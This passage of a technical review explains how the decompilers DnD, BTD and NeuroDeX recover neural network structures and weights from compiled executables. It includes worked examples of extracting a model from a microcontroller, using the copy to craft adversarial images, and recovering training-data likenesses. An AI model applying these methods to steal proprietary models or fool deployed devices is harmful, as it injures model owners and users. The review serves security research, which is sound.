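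They compiled each network with Glow for x86-64, AArch64 (64-bit Arm) and Thumb, the compact instruction set of Arm microcontrollers, producing nine executables. With TVM they produced six, for x86-64 and Thumb only, because as far as they knew TVM's ahead-of-time compiler did not support AArch64.

All 15 rebuilt networks had the same structure as the originals and gave the same labels on 10,000 inputs. The paper explains how DnD recovers a convolution's filter size, padding and stride, but not how it recovers groups, a setting that restricts each filter to some of the input channels. MobileNets v2 relies heavily on grouped convolutions, so the matching labels are good evidence that DnD also recovers this setting correctly.

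The tests show that the method can be exact across quite different machine code, but they give less evidence of how often it would succeed on networks its developers did not choose. Wu and colleagues also give no running times.

### An attack on a microcontroller

Wu and colleagues also tried DnD on a real device, the NXP board mentioned earlier. They used NXP's development tools, which include Glow, to build a program that classified CIFAR-10 images with ResNet v1, and installed it on the board. They copied the program out through the debug port and decompiled it. On 1,000 images, the decompiled model gave the same results on a desktop computer as the original did on the board.

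The next step was to use the copy to fool the board with adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that a network misclassifies them. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the weights and can calculate how each pixel affects the network's error, change every pixel in the direction that increases the error, and repeat. Without the weights, the attacker has to find alterations another way, often by calculating them on a substitute network and hoping they also work on the real one.

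Wu and colleagues used both methods to make adversarial versions of the 1,000 images, limiting the change to 0.03. That is about eight of a pixel's 256 brightness levels if brightness runs from 0 to 1.

| Images shown to the board | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 88.4% |
| Altered by a black-box attack | 57.3% |
| Altered using the recovered network | 11.4% |

The recovered network made the attack much stronger. Some of the difference may come from the choice of attacks, since Wu and colleagues tried only one white-box and one black-box attack, each from a different software library, and a better black-box attack might have narrowed the gap. But the white-box attack was effective regardless of that comparison, since alterations calculated entirely on the copy reduced the board's accuracy to about the level of random guessing among CIFAR-10's ten classes.

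The attacker in this experiment needed a working debug port, which the board had by design because it was a development kit. A manufacturer can disable the port on a finished product, and the attacker would then need another way to get the program.

### What DnD cannot decompile

Most of the operators that DnD does not support are for sorting, searching or selecting, such as TopK, which picks the largest values from a list. Others are recurrent, meaning they use their own output as their next input. DnD's notation cannot express recurrence, so DnD cannot handle an LSTM, an operator once common in speech and text networks. Wu and colleagues had no templates for two more operators because Glow could not compile them. One was Erf, a mathematical function that many transformer networks use in their activations. Making templates with a second compiler would probably let DnD support these two,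 but supporting sorting and recurrence would require changes to the method itself.

DnD also needs a disassembler and a symbolic execution engine for the target processor. Graphics processors and other accelerators use many different instruction sets, and their makers often keep the details private. Nvidia, for example, supplies tools that translate its machine code into assembly language but does not explain most of that language. DnD cannot handle executables from XLA and NNFusion either, because their arithmetic is in a library whose routines DnD would first have to identify.

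DnD needs readable code and a reasonably accurate control-flow graph, so it cannot analyze packed or encrypted programs. Obfuscation could interfere at several points, starting with the search for nested loops. Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2025) say these loops let attackers quickly work out what an operator does. When Wu and colleagues published DnD in 2022, they knew of no obfuscated network executables, and they treated removing obfuscation as a separate problem.

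### Optimised code and larger networks

Li and colleagues, who developed the rival decompiler NeuroDeX, write that DnD fails on executables compiled with optimisation, that symbolic execution takes too much computation for larger networks, and that Wu and colleagues tested only three small networks. Li and colleagues did not run DnD themselves, and compared NeuroDeX with BTD instead.

DnD did recover networks from optimised code, so the claim about optimisation is too broad. Li and colleagues themselves state that Glow applies all its optimisations by default, as do Liu and colleagues. Nine of the 15 executables in DnD's tests came from Glow, and Wu and colleagues do not mention turning any optimisations off. They report that the compiler had fused convolutions with ReLUs, and the sample of Glow's x86 code they print is full of vector instructions.

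TVM is a harder case. According to Li and colleagues, Glow fuses almost nothing except a convolution with the activation after it, which is exactly the pattern that DnD's splitting rule expects. At its highest setting, TVM can also fuse a convolution with several multiplications and additions, including the addition at the end of a shortcut. If the small convolution were part of such a group, its formula would be:

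```
ReLU(Sum(Mul(input[i+u][j+v], filter[u][v])) + shortcut[i][j])
```

DnD's rule would split off the ReLU but leave the shortcut attached to the sum, so the tree would no longer match a plain convolution. Wu and colleagues describe no step that would separate the shortcut from the sum, and they do not give the optimisation level of their six TVM executables. Liu and colleagues make a narrower criticism, that DnD "does not deeply explore the impact of compiler optimizations", and the evidence supports it.

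It is harder to judge whether DnD is too slow for large networks. The MNIST classifier and ResNet v1 are tiny, but MobileNets v2 is not especially small by the standards of this research. Of the 12 networks Li and colleagues used to test NeuroDeX, five have fewer weights than MobileNets v2 and six have more. The largest, VGG16, has about 40 times as many weights as MobileNets v2.

The number of weights should have little effect on DnD's symbolic execution, which goes through each loop once, however many times the loop would really run. More weights mean more data to copy at the end. Longer and more complicated code could slow DnD down, such as heavily unrolled loops or many checks for padding, since each check can split the execution in two. Li and colleagues may be right about how much computation DnD needs, but they give no measurements of it to support their claim.

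DnD is also less independent of compilers than the 2022 paper suggests. Several of its authors later developed NeuroScope, which identifies operators from their inputs and outputs instead of their code. In the NeuroScope paper, Wu, Zou and colleagues write that DnD assumes code patterns and data layouts typical of Glow and TVM and relies on rules designed for those two compilers. DnD can therefore extract an operator's formula only if the loops match the patterns it assumes.

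## Recovering a network from recorded execution traces

Liu and colleagues presented BTD ("Bin to DNN") at the USENIX Security conference in August 2023. It records a run of the program it decompiles and reads the actual memory addresses from the recording, whereas DnD has to work out loop counters and address formulas from the code alone. BTD labels each function with an operator type, connects the operators by comparing memory addresses, and then symbolically executes part of the recording to find the operators' attributes and the order of the weights. It handles only 64-bit x86 programs.

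One run with a meaningless image is enough, because the image's contents don't affect which instructions run or which addresses they use. If the small convolution's input were nine zeros, the first output would be 0 instead of 37, but the program would still multiply the same four input cells by the same four weights, which are in memory whatever the input is. As Liu and colleagues point out, there is "only one valid execution path", so symbolic execution does not lead to path explosion.

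### Labelling the functions

BTD starts from a disassembly made with the commercial tool IDA Pro. It takes only each function's opcodes, which are the instruction names without the registers or addresses they act on. Many x86 opcodes do nearly the same thing. For example, `mulps` and `vmulps` both multiply several pairs of numbers at once. A classifier that treated them as unrelated words would have to learn each one separately.

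BTD therefore splits opcodes into recurring pieces with byte pair encoding, a method that translation software uses for rare words. It starts with single letters and repeatedly joins the most frequent pair of neighbouring pieces. Eventually `mulps` becomes a single piece, which `vmulps` also contains.

The classifier is an LSTM with one layer of 128 units. It reads the pieces of a function in order and predicts which operator types the function contains, out of 14 for the Glow executables and 30 for the TVM ones. If it finds more than one type, the compiler has fused several operators into the function. If it finds none, the function is probably a helper, such as one that manages memory. The classifier does not give the order of fused operators, which BTD finds later from the function's formula.

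Liu and colleagues trained the classifier on 15 image-classification networks from ONNX Zoo, leaving out the networks they planned to test. They compiled each one with TVM and Glow, which can report the operators in every function they produce, so nobody had to label the training data by hand. Training took less than an hour, and the trained classifier takes about a second to do the labelling.

### Connecting the operators

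BTD finds the network's topology by recording the input and output addresses passed to each operator function. It records them with Pin, an Intel tool that inserts code into a running program, and connects two operators when the output address of one matches the input address of the other. This takes a few seconds and does not require knowing what the operators do.

The later steps do require knowing which argument is which, so Liu and colleagues wrote a table of argument orders for each compiler. TVM gives an unfused convolution the addresses of its input, weights and output, in that order. Glow puts the output first, followed by the input, weights and biases. BTD looks up the entry for the operator's type, so a wrong label can make it mistake one kind of data for another.

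### From a recording to a formula

Recording one convolution in full with Pin can take several hours and fill hundreds of gigabytes. Most of the trace is repetition, so BTD keeps only one pass of the outermost loop, as long as that pass contains the complete calculation of at least one output cell. In the small convolution, the first pass computes both cells of the output's top row, with values 37 and 47.

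One pass can still fill several gigabytes, so BTD shortens it by taint analysis, working backwards from the output. The recording contains the address of every memory access, so BTD can see directly whether two instructions used the same cell. It does this only for convolutions and fully connected layers, which generally have the longest recordings. The table gives the average number of instructions for a convolution:

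| Compiler | Recorded | Left after taint analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Glow, ordinary convolutions | 12,494,354 | 104,377 |
| TVM, no optimisation | 368,697 | 41,571 |
| TVM, full optimisation | 403,949 | 63,527 |

BTD then executes the remaining instructions on symbols. Liu and colleagues wrote their own engine for this because existing ones did not support the vector instructions that these programs use throughout. When an instruction loads a number, the engine uses the number's address as its symbol. The paper's example is a convolution the same size as the small one, and its formula for the first output cell, with `mem` standing for the number at an address, is:

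```
out = mem[29b8] * mem[4470]
    + mem[29bc] * mem[4474]
    + mem[29c4] * mem[4478]
    + mem[29c8] * mem[447c]
```

The addresses are in hexadecimal, where digits run from 0 to 9 and then a to f. BTD uses the function's arguments to identify the addresses on the left as belonging to the input and those on the right as belonging to the weights. If these addresses held the small convolution's numbers, the formula would be 1·1 + 2·2 + 4·3 + 5·4 = 37.

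### Reading attributes from addresses

BTD gets the attributes from the spacing of the addresses. The four input addresses are at offsets of 0, 4, 12 and 16 bytes from the lowest one. Each number takes four bytes, so the first two are neighbours and a gap follows them. The filter is therefore two cells wide, and since BTD assumes square filters, it is 2 × 2. A 2 × 2 filter accounts for all four products in the formula, so there is only one input channel. The second row of the input starts 12 bytes after the first, so each row holds 12/4 = 3 numbers, and the input is 3 × 3.

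For the padding, BTD compares the convolution's input with the previous operator's output. A compiler can add padding by copying the data into a larger block of zeros, in which case the convolution reads a larger grid than the previous operator wrote. If the previous operator wrote a single cell and the convolution reads a 3 × 3 grid, the padding is (3 − 1)/2 = 1. (The paper prints this calculation as (3 − 2)/2, which is a misprint.)

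The formula for one output cell uses only one filter, so it doesn't show how many filters there are. To count them, BTD runs the program again and records only memory addresses, which is much faster than recording every instruction. This gives the size of the whole block of weights. Suppose the block is 18,432 bytes long, and the formula has already shown that there are 16 input channels and that the filters are 3 × 3:

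```
weights in the block:   18,432 / 4  = 4,608
weights in one filter:  16 × 3 × 3  = 144
filters:                4,608 / 144 = 32
```

Each filter produces one output channel, so the convolution has 32 output channels.

The same recording gives the sizes of the input and output blocks. BTD divides each size by the number of channels and takes the square root to get the height of each grid, assuming that images are square. It then calculates the stride from the formula for the output size, although rounding can leave more than one possible stride, as with the first layer of a vision transformer.

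BTD finds the stride of a pooling operator more directly, by extracting the formulas for two neighbouring output cells and comparing the lowest input address in each. If the second address is 8 bytes after the first, the stride is 2. This comparison should also work for convolutions, but Liu and colleagues describe it only for pooling.

Most other operators are simpler. For the fully connected layer with four inputs and two scores, the formula for one score contains four products, and the output block is 8 bytes long, enough for two numbers. An embedding, which looks up a list of numbers for each word, is even simpler in Glow's code because Glow copies the list with a standard routine, and the number of bytes copied gives the list's length.

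Of the 163 ONNX operators that Liu and colleagues examined, 36 have attributes that need a pattern like these, and BTD has patterns for 22 of them. They estimate that adding a simple operator takes a few hours and adding a heavily optimised one takes several days. Four of the missing operators are integer convolutions and matrix products, which they expected to be rare.

### Putting the weights back in order

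Copying the weights is easy. Pin saves them to disk while the program runs, starting at the address in the function's arguments. But compilers often rearrange the weights for speed, which makes their original order difficult to recover.

In the standard order, [O, I, K, K], O filters follow one another, each with I channels of K × K weights. In the order [O/A, I, K, K, A], the compiler divides the filters into groups of A and, within each group, puts the A weights for the same position side by side. In Liu and colleagues' example, 64 filters with three channels of 3 × 3 weights change from [64, 3, 3, 3] to [8, 3, 3, 3, 8].

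Suppose we number the filters, channels, rows and columns from 0 and call them o, i, u and v. The position of a weight in the block, counted in numbers and not bytes, is then:

```
standard:    ((o*I + i)*K + u)*K + v
rearranged:  (((floor(o/A)*I + i)*K + u)*K + v)*A + (o mod A)
```

Here "o mod A" is the remainder after dividing o by A. If the small convolution had eight filters and A were 8, the first filter's four weights would be at positions 0, 1, 2 and 3 in the standard order and at 0, 8, 16 and 24 in the rearranged one. The weights in the formula for one output cell would then be 32 bytes apart, and dividing 32 by the 4 bytes in each weight gives A = 8.

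Liu and colleagues print parts of the formulas for a convolution from three executables. Glow's weights are 4 bytes apart, while TVM's are 128 bytes apart with or without optimisation, which would fit weights from 32 filters stored side by side. The formulas are otherwise almost the same, but Glow's also takes the maximum of the sum and 0.

TVM can also group the input channels, which gives the layout [O/B, I/A, K, K, A, B]. In the paper's example, a convolution has 256 3 × 3 filters and 128 input channels. The weights for one output cell are at positions 0, 1024, 2048, 32, 1056, 2080, 64 and so on. In this layout, the next cell in a filter's row is A × B positions later, and the same cell in the next channel is B positions later. So A × B is 1024 and B is 32, which means A is also 32. The block's layout is therefore [8, 4, 3, 3, 32, 32], and BTD can use it to put every weight back in its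 place.

### Tests on 65 executables

Liu and colleagues tested BTD on six image classifiers and FastText, a small text network. They compiled each with three versions of Glow and three of TVM, using TVM both with and without optimisation, which made 63 executables. Two VGG11 executables from NNFusion brought the total to 65. BTD produced a correct network from 59 of them without help. The other six came from ResNet18 compiled with TVM.

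Liu and colleagues used the test described earlier for the TVM and Glow executables, recompiling each recovered network and comparing its outputs with the original program's. They tested FastText on 50 random inputs. The recompiled programs were about as large and as fast as the originals.

The recovered network's scores can differ slightly from the original executable's if it runs in PyTorch without being recompiled. In an example from the code and data that Liu and colleagues released, a VGG16 executable and its PyTorch copy both predicted class 282, with scores of 9.341150 and 9.341153. The conference's reviewers gave the release a badge for reproduced results.

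BTD also recovered two recurrent text networks, which DnD cannot represent. Glow breaks an LSTM into fully connected layers and element-by-element operators, and BTD already supports both. The recovery was shown only for executables compiled with Glow, because neither TVM nor NNFusion could compile the two networks correctly.

For a given network and optimisation level, the results were the same across all tested versions of a compiler. To judge whether future versions might cause problems, Liu and colleagues reviewed two years of compiler changes, up to April 2022. Of 4,292 changes to TVM, 121 affected code generation for ordinary processors. Only three of those were longer than 100 lines, and none changed the code in a way that would affect BTD. This is good evidence that the address patterns are stable, but weaker evidence that the classifier is, since Li and colleagues report that BTD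 trains it separately for each compiler version.

The reported running times differ somewhat. The paper gives 60 hours for all 65 executables. According to the notes with the released code, recording and filtering the traces took more than a week and used nearly a terabyte of disk space, and everything else took about 24 hours. Li and colleagues later timed BTD on 12 executables and found that labelling the operators and recovering their attributes took between 1.5 and 72 minutes per executable. Any of these times would be practical for an attacker who wants one particular network.

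### Finding and fixing errors

BTD checks its own results with six rules. It can correct the first four kinds of error automatically:

| What should be true | What BTD does otherwise |
|---|---|
| A convolution's dimensions are whole numbers | Calculates them again from the neighbouring operators |
| Both inputs of an addition come from other operators | Relabels it as a bias addition |
| The output of a split is smaller than its input | Relabels it as a concatenation, which joins data together |
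| A function labelled as containing a ReLU takes a maximum | Removes the ReLU from the label |
| The classifier is at least 80% confident, if the label checks found no error | Asks the analyst |
| An operator's input has the same shape as the previous output | Asks the analyst |

The first rule corrected BTD's results for the three ResNet18 executables that TVM had compiled without optimisation. TVM had inserted a step that rearranged the data before one of the convolutions, so the gaps between the input addresses no longer matched the shape of the filter. As a result, BTD calculated that the convolution had 8.44 filters, each 6 × 6 with 16 input channels.

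Since there can't be 8.44 filters, BTD took the channel counts from the neighbouring operators instead, which gave 64 input channels and 128 output channels. The formula contained 576 products, or nine for each input channel, so the filters had to be 3 × 3. The wrong answer had also fitted the number of products, because 16 × 6 × 6 is 576.

The rules did not catch the roughly 73,000 weights that BTD put in the wrong order in the three fully optimised ResNet18 executables. The rules check types and sizes, and BTD had recovered all the sizes correctly. Liu and colleagues think that TVM's automatic search for fast code had produced an order their patterns did not cover. BTD correctly handled 33 of the 34 convolutions that the search had rearranged.

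Both failures probably involved the same convolution. The one BTD corrected has 128 × 64 × 3 × 3 = 73,728 weights, and BTD misplaced the same number of weights in the optimised executables.

### Attacks with the recovered network

Liu and colleagues also tested how much a decompiled network helps an attacker. Using a ResNet18 executable that TVM had compiled with full optimisation, they compared an attacker who could only run the program with one who had decompiled it with BTD.

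The first experiment counted how many adversarial examples each attacker could produce in 20 minutes. The attacker without the weights used a published method that tries small changes to an image and keeps those that help. The attacker with the recovered network used projected gradient descent, a white-box attack, with 40 small steps. Both could change a pixel by at most 0.3.

The attacker with the recovered network produced 34,780 adversarial examples, and the other attacker produced 228. The paper reports a 151.4-fold difference, but the ratio of the two counts is about 152.5.

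That ratio depends partly on the set-up. The limit of 0.3 is ten times the one Wu and colleagues used in their attack on the microcontroller, and changes that large can be easy to see. The ratio also reflects speed, because the recovered network could run on a graphics card, which processes many images at once, while the executable runs on an ordinary processor. This speed is an advantage of having the network, but it makes the ratio a poor measure of how much the weights themselves help. Wu and colleagues' experiment is better evidence on that point because they measured how often the altered images fooled the device.

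In the second experiment, the attacker tried to extract knowledge of the training data using DeepInversion. This method starts with a trained network and no data, and repeatedly adjusts images until they resemble the training data. Other researchers have shown that such images can train a new network to competitive accuracy. DeepInversion needs the weights to calculate each adjustment, so for the attacker without them, Liu and colleagues used a trial-and-error search instead.

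The recovered network yielded recognisable images, while the executable alone gave only noise. Liu and colleagues compared the images by eye and did not report training a new network on them, so the experiment shows that recovering the network makes the attack possible, but not how much an attacker would gain from it.

Both experiments used the combination of network, compiler and settings for which BTD had misplaced 73,000 weights. Liu and colleagues do not say whether they corrected the weights by hand before the attacks. If they did, they used information from the original model that a real attacker would lack. Otherwise, the attacks worked even with a faulty copy.

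### The dispute over the classifier

Liu and colleagues report that the classifier's labels were 100% accurate for Glow and between 98.15% and 100% accurate for TVM. The classifier sometimes reported a ReLU that was not there, because a ReLU often followed a convolution in the training data. It also confused additions with bias additions, which have similar code. After BTD applied its rules, all the labels were correct.

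Li and colleagues, who developed NeuroDeX, dispute these figures. They found that about 57.9% of the TVM training data and 18.3% of the Glow training data also appeared in the test data. Liu and colleagues had kept the test networks out of the training set, but different networks often contain operators of the same type and size. Such operators probably compile to the same instructions, since the weights are stored outside the function. The classifier could then have identified many test functions because it had been trained on identical ones.

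Li and colleagues removed the duplicates, retrained the classifier with BTD's default settings and tested it on the six image classifiers. They measured both exact-label accuracy, which counts a function as correct only if the yes-or-no answers for all operator types are right, and per-class accuracy, which counts each answer separately. If there are 20 operator types and the classifier labels a convolution as a pooling operator, its answers for convolution and pooling are wrong but the other 18 are right. The label is useless, but the per-class accuracy for that function is still 18/20 = 90%.

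| Executables | Exact-label accuracy | Per-class accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| TVM 0.7, no optimisation | 80.4% | 96.42% |
| TVM 0.8, no optimisation | 64.43% | 94.57% |
| TVM 0.9, no optimisation | 61.31% | 98.50% |
| TVM 0.7, full optimisation | 70.33% | 98.04% |
| TVM 0.8, full optimisation | 57.67% | 97.05% |
| TVM 0.9, full optimisation | 54.86% | 97.10% |
| Glow 2020 | 72.57% | 97.33% |
| Glow 2021 | 79.36% | 98.48% |
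| Glow 2022 | 78.99% | 96.91% |

These are averages over the six networks. The worst single result was 2.94%, for MobileNet compiled with TVM 0.9 and full optimisation.

Per-class accuracy is a poor measure here because nearly all the correct labels are "no". TVM has 30 operator types, so a classifier that always output "no" would score 29/30, or 96.7%, on any function containing one operator. Most of the retrained classifier's per-class scores are close to that.

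Liu and colleagues say they count a prediction as correct only if it describes exactly the right operation, but their original figures also look like per-class scores. An unoptimised Inception executable has about 615 functions, so one wrong label would lower exact-label accuracy to 99.84%. They report 99.98% for two of the three TVM versions, which is possible only if they scored units smaller than a function or averaged several runs.

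The retrained scores may be somewhat too low, since removing the duplicates left the classifier with less than half of its TVM training data, which could explain some of the drop in accuracy. The duplicates are also realistic in one respect, because many companies train a well-known design on their own data, and an attacker could train the classifier on public networks that contain the same operators. The retrained scores are the better guide for an unfamiliar design.

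In *Protecting Floating-Point Computation for Deep Neural Network Binaries with Mixed Boolean-Arithmetic Obfuscation*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) still report a 100% function reconstruction rate for BTD on unprotected programs.

The criticism applies only to the labels. After Li and colleagues corrected the wrong labels, BTD recovered every attribute, and all the rebuilt networks gave the right outputs. A real attacker would have to find the wrong labels without knowing the right ones. BTD's rules can correct a few common confusions, such as a false ReLU label, but Li and colleagues do not report how many of the retrained classifier's errors the rules would have corrected.

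## Recovery with language models and dynamic analysis

Symbolic execution requires more computation than any other part of BTD, and Liu and colleagues added taint analysis largely to reduce that computation. NeuroDeX, which Li and colleagues published in 2025, does not use symbolic execution. It reads the sizes of an operator's data from the executable, uses a large language model to identify what the decompiled code computes, and runs the program to find the rest.

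This makes NeuroDeX faster than BTD and lets it work on Arm programs as well as x86. But it lacks the formula that, in DnD and BTD, shows what a function computes for every input. A language model's answer can be wrong, so NeuroDeX depends more on checking its results.

### Sizes from TVM's own checks

A function compiled by TVM begins by checking its arguments. If the caller passes a grid of the wrong size, the function returns an error instead of reading beyond the end of the data. The correct sizes are constants in these checks, so anyone who can read the code can read the sizes. For the small convolution, they would be:

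```
input:   1, 1, 3, 3    (images, channels, height, width)
filter:  1, 1, 2, 2    (filters, input channels, height, width)
output:  1, 1, 2, 2    (images, channels, height, width)
```

In *LibSteal* (2023), Zhang, Wang and Wu had already used these checks. Their tool finds the call to TVM's error routine, works back to the comparisons that lead to it, and groups the constants by memory address. NeuroDeX also identifies the number format and any rearrangement of the data. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, an operator's first argument has size (1, 28, 28, 28, 4) and its second has size (1, 112, 28, 28). The compiler had divided 112 channels into 28 groups of four, and this operator puts them back in the usual order.

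The checks on a convolution's filter give the six-part layout that BTD has to infer from the gaps between addresses. NeuroDeX copies the weights from memory while the program runs and uses the layout to reorder them. This should prevent errors like BTD's 73,000 misplaced weights, but Li and colleagues' tests don't show that it does, because BTD also put every weight in the right place on their executables once its labels were correct.

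Glow's programs have no such checks. NeuroDeX instead records which memory each function reads and writes. It gets a convolution's filter width from the decompiled code, where two neighbouring loops have the same count, and the number of filters from the number of biases. The rest is division:

input channels = weights / (filters × K²)

For the small convolution, this gives 4/(1 × 2²) = 1.

### Naming the operators

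Input and output sizes are enough to identify some operators. A function that turns a 1 × 1000 × 1 × 1 block into a 1 × 1000 block only flattens it. A ReLU is harder to identify because its output is the same size as its input, which is also true of a softmax, a square root or an absolute value.

LibSteal chooses among such candidates by generating layers that fit the sizes, compiling each with TVM, and measuring how closely its loops resemble those of the unknown function. For one function from VGG16, the similarity was 0.94 for max pooling, 0.52 for average pooling and 0.27 for a convolution. REDLC (2024) also relies on learned patterns in TVM's code. According to *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026), REDLC combines several kinds of neural network to turn TVM executables into models for the Keras framework, and recovered 18 common networks with 99%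 accuracy.

Li and colleagues first tried to identify operators with a simpler method, which measured the shares of addition, multiplication and other operations in each decompiled function's arithmetic. This didn't work well because different operators had very similar shares. NeuroDeX therefore gives GPT-4o the C-like code that Ghidra produces, with a list of candidate operators, and asks which one the function implements. The sizes shorten this list for programs compiled with TVM, but for those compiled with Glow it contains every operator that NeuroDeX supports.

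GPT-4o needs no examples from the particular compiler version, whereas BTD needs a newly trained classifier for each version. NeuroDeX correctly labelled 99.22% of the operators in TVM executables and 97.62% in Glow executables. The retrained BTD classifier averaged between 55% and 80%, depending on the compiler and settings.

The choice of language model makes a large difference, especially for Glow. Li and colleagues tried four others on three networks, and the table gives the lowest accuracy of each:

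| Language model | Lowest accuracy, TVM | Lowest accuracy, Glow |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 97.06% | 97.67% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 93.94% | 96.12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.47% | 81.40% |
| GPT-4o mini | 81.01% | 31.43% |

These models all date from 2024 or 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since. An attacker using a current model would probably get fewer wrong labels, but the rest of the method would be no more accurate.

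### Fused operators and connections

Suppose TVM fuses the small convolution with a bias addition, the addition at the end of a shortcut, and a ReLU. The fused function has five arguments: the input, the filter, the bias, the shortcut data, and the output. NeuroDeX has to determine what the function does with the bias and the shortcut data.

NeuroDeX first compares the addresses of the shortcut and the bias with the output addresses of earlier operators. The shortcut's address matches one of them, so NeuroDeX records a shortcut addition. The bias's address matches none, so NeuroDeX finds the instruction that first reads the bias and uses taint analysis to follow the value to the next multiplication or addition. Here it reaches an addition; a multiplication would usually come from batch normalisation. Finally, the language model checks the end of the decompiled function for an activation and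 finds the ReLU.

DnD's splitting rule cannot separate this combination. NeuroDeX's rules cover a convolution or fully connected layer followed by any number of multiplications and additions and then an activation. They also cover a few combinations of operators that only rearrange data. NeuroDeX would need new rules for a compiler that fused operators in other ways.

NeuroDeX connects the operators in the same way as BTD, by matching addresses in a recording. LibSteal shows what an attacker loses without one. TVM compiles identical layers into a single function, and LibSteal, which never runs the program, can't tell how many times the network calls it. Zhang and colleagues therefore recovered incomplete networks, which they retrained from scratch because LibSteal doesn't recover weights:

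| Network | Layers recovered | Accuracy of original | Accuracy of retrained copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST classifier | 10 of 11 | 99.17% | 99.04% |
| VGG16 | 38 of 60 | 93.16% | 90.59% |
| ResNet20 | 49 of 72 | 91.65% | 83.92% |
| MobileNet | 66 of 91 | 83.16% | 75.00% |

Some of the missing layers were dropout layers, which only have an effect during training. Most of the others were repeats. Zhang and colleagues had also restricted themselves to TVM's library file and did not use the separate files that hold the connections and weights.

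### Stride and padding

TVM's checks give a convolution's input, filter and output sizes, but not its stride or padding. NeuroDeX tries values for these in ascending order, starting with a stride of 1 and no padding, and accepts the first pair that satisfies the formula for output size.

The first pair is not always the right one. With an input 7 cells wide, a 3 × 3 filter and an output 3 cells wide, two pairs fit:

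```
stride 2, padding 0:  floor((7 + 0 − 3)/2) + 1 = 3
stride 3, padding 1:  floor((7 + 2 − 3)/3) + 1 = 3
```

NeuroDeX would choose the first. The same problem affects some more common layers:

| Layer | In | K | Out | True stride and padding | First pair that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stride-2 convolution on a very small grid | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 and 1 | 1 and 0 |
| First step of a vision transformer | 224 | 16 | 14 | 16 and 0 | 15 and 0 |

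In both cases, the rebuilt layer would have the right sizes and weights but would apply the filter in the wrong places. Li and colleagues' tests would not have revealed this because their image classifiers mostly use strides of 1 and 2 on larger grids, where the first pair that fits is the right one.

NeuroDeX already uses a better method for max pooling. It records the operator's input and output, computes the pooling with different filter sizes, strides and paddings, and stops when the result matches the recorded output exactly. This would also work for convolutions. For example, if the input is a single row of the numbers 1 to 7 and the filter is three ones, a stride of 2 without padding gives 6, 12 and 18, while a stride of 3 with a zero at each end gives 3, 12 and 13, so one recorded output is enough to tell them apart.

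The recorded input has to contain different values, although Li and colleagues write that any valid input will do. If every cell of a grid holds the same number, max pooling returns that number whatever the filter size, so a blank image could produce a false match. A random image would avoid the problem.

For average pooling, the language model reads the filter size from a constant in the code. A multiplication by 0.020408, which is 1/49, means the filter is 7 × 7. In one case, GPT-4o read 0.00591716, which is 1/169, as a filter 17 cells wide instead of 13. A conventional program could calculate the width exactly as the square root of the constant's reciprocal.

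### Results, repairs and running time

Li and colleagues tested NeuroDeX on 96 executables made from 12 networks. Of these, 54 repeated combinations of network, compiler and settings from BTD's tests. Another 24 were compiled with the more recent TVM 0.17, ten were for 64-bit Arm processors, and eight were quantised.

NeuroDeX recovered nearly all the attributes of the 88 executables that were not quantised. After Li and colleagues corrected the remaining errors, the rebuilt networks gave labels identical to the executables' and scores almost identical to theirs, on 500 inputs for most networks and 100 for two. The exception was Inception compiled with Glow, where the rebuilt network's scores differed and its labels matched the executable's on only 96.4% of the images. The rebuilt network's labels matched the original model file's on every image, so Li and colleagues attribute the difference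 to precision that Glow lost during compilation.

Some of the corrections were manual. In 36.2% of the labelling errors, the compiler had split one operator into several functions, which NeuroDeX can repair by recognising known patterns. Another 13.8% were wrong activations, which it finds by comparing values inside the rebuilt network with those in the running program. The other half can crash the rebuilt network, and an analyst then has to read the decompiled code and correct the label.

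Each program had few such errors. The lowest accuracy for any executable was 86.36%, for VGG16 compiled with the 2020 version of Glow, with three wrong labels among 22 functions. A real attacker could make the same repairs, because they require only the executable.

To compare running times, Li and colleagues used 12 executables made from four networks. BTD took almost four hours in total to label the operators and recover their attributes, and NeuroDeX took 29 minutes. The average saving depended on the compiler:

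| Executables | BTD's time divided by NeuroDeX's |
|---|---|
| TVM, no optimisation | 6.79 |
| TVM, full optimisation | 2.77 |
| Glow | 12.76 |

These times exclude the initial disassembly, rebuilding the network and any manual repairs. For one small network compiled with TVM at full optimisation, the difference was only 12 seconds. The saving would matter mainly to someone searching through hundreds of apps.

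NeuroDeX has been shown to work only on image networks. Li and colleagues expect language models to require much more work, partly because compilers break their attention layers into many small operators. In 2025 they knew of no mature tool that could compile a language model into a standalone executable. Ngo's compiler for microcontrollers now does this for a small language model.

### Quantised networks

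To quantise a network, the compiler divides each weight by a scale factor and rounds the result to a whole number. With a scale of 0.05, the small convolution's weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4 become 20, 40, 60 and 80. If we leave the input as it is, the first output cell is:

```
20·1 + 40·2 + 60·4 + 80·5 = 740
740 × 0.05                = 37
```

A weight of 1.01 would also have become 20, so nobody can recover the original weights exactly.

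A decompiler can copy integers from memory as easily as decimals, but the scale is harder to find because the program uses only integer arithmetic. It multiplies by a large integer and drops the last binary digits of the result, instead of multiplying by a small decimal. In Li and colleagues' example, it multiplies by 1,868,940,544 and drops the last 40 binary digits, which is the same as multiplying by about 0.0017. NeuroDeX finds these constants in the decompiled code and applies them to the weights.

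TVM can use one scale for the whole network or use sample data to choose a separate scale for each operator. With a single scale, the constants bring the weights close to their original values. With separate scales, optimisation mixes the scale factors with the network's other multiplications, and NeuroDeX cannot reliably tell them apart. Each layer's weights are then correct except for one unknown multiplier. For example, if NeuroDeX recovered the small filter as 2, 4, 6 and 8, a multiplier of 0.5 would correct all four weights.

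NeuroDeX runs the executable on a set of images, records the labels, and trains the multipliers until the copy produces similar outputs, keeping the recovered weights fixed. ResNet18 has 11.7 million weights but only about 20 layers that contain them, so there are few multipliers to learn.

Li and colleagues used 5,000 images for this. When they used the same images to train networks that had the right structure but started with random weights, the best copy chose the same label as the executable only 0.6% of the time. The recovered integers therefore contain most of what the attacker needs.

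They tested four networks with each kind of scale. The table gives the lowest agreement between a copy and its executable, with 1,000 possible labels:

| Scales | Same first choice | Executable's label among the copy's first five |
|---|---|---|
| One for the whole network | 26.4% | 40.6% |
| Separate for each operator | 73.0% | 96.4% |

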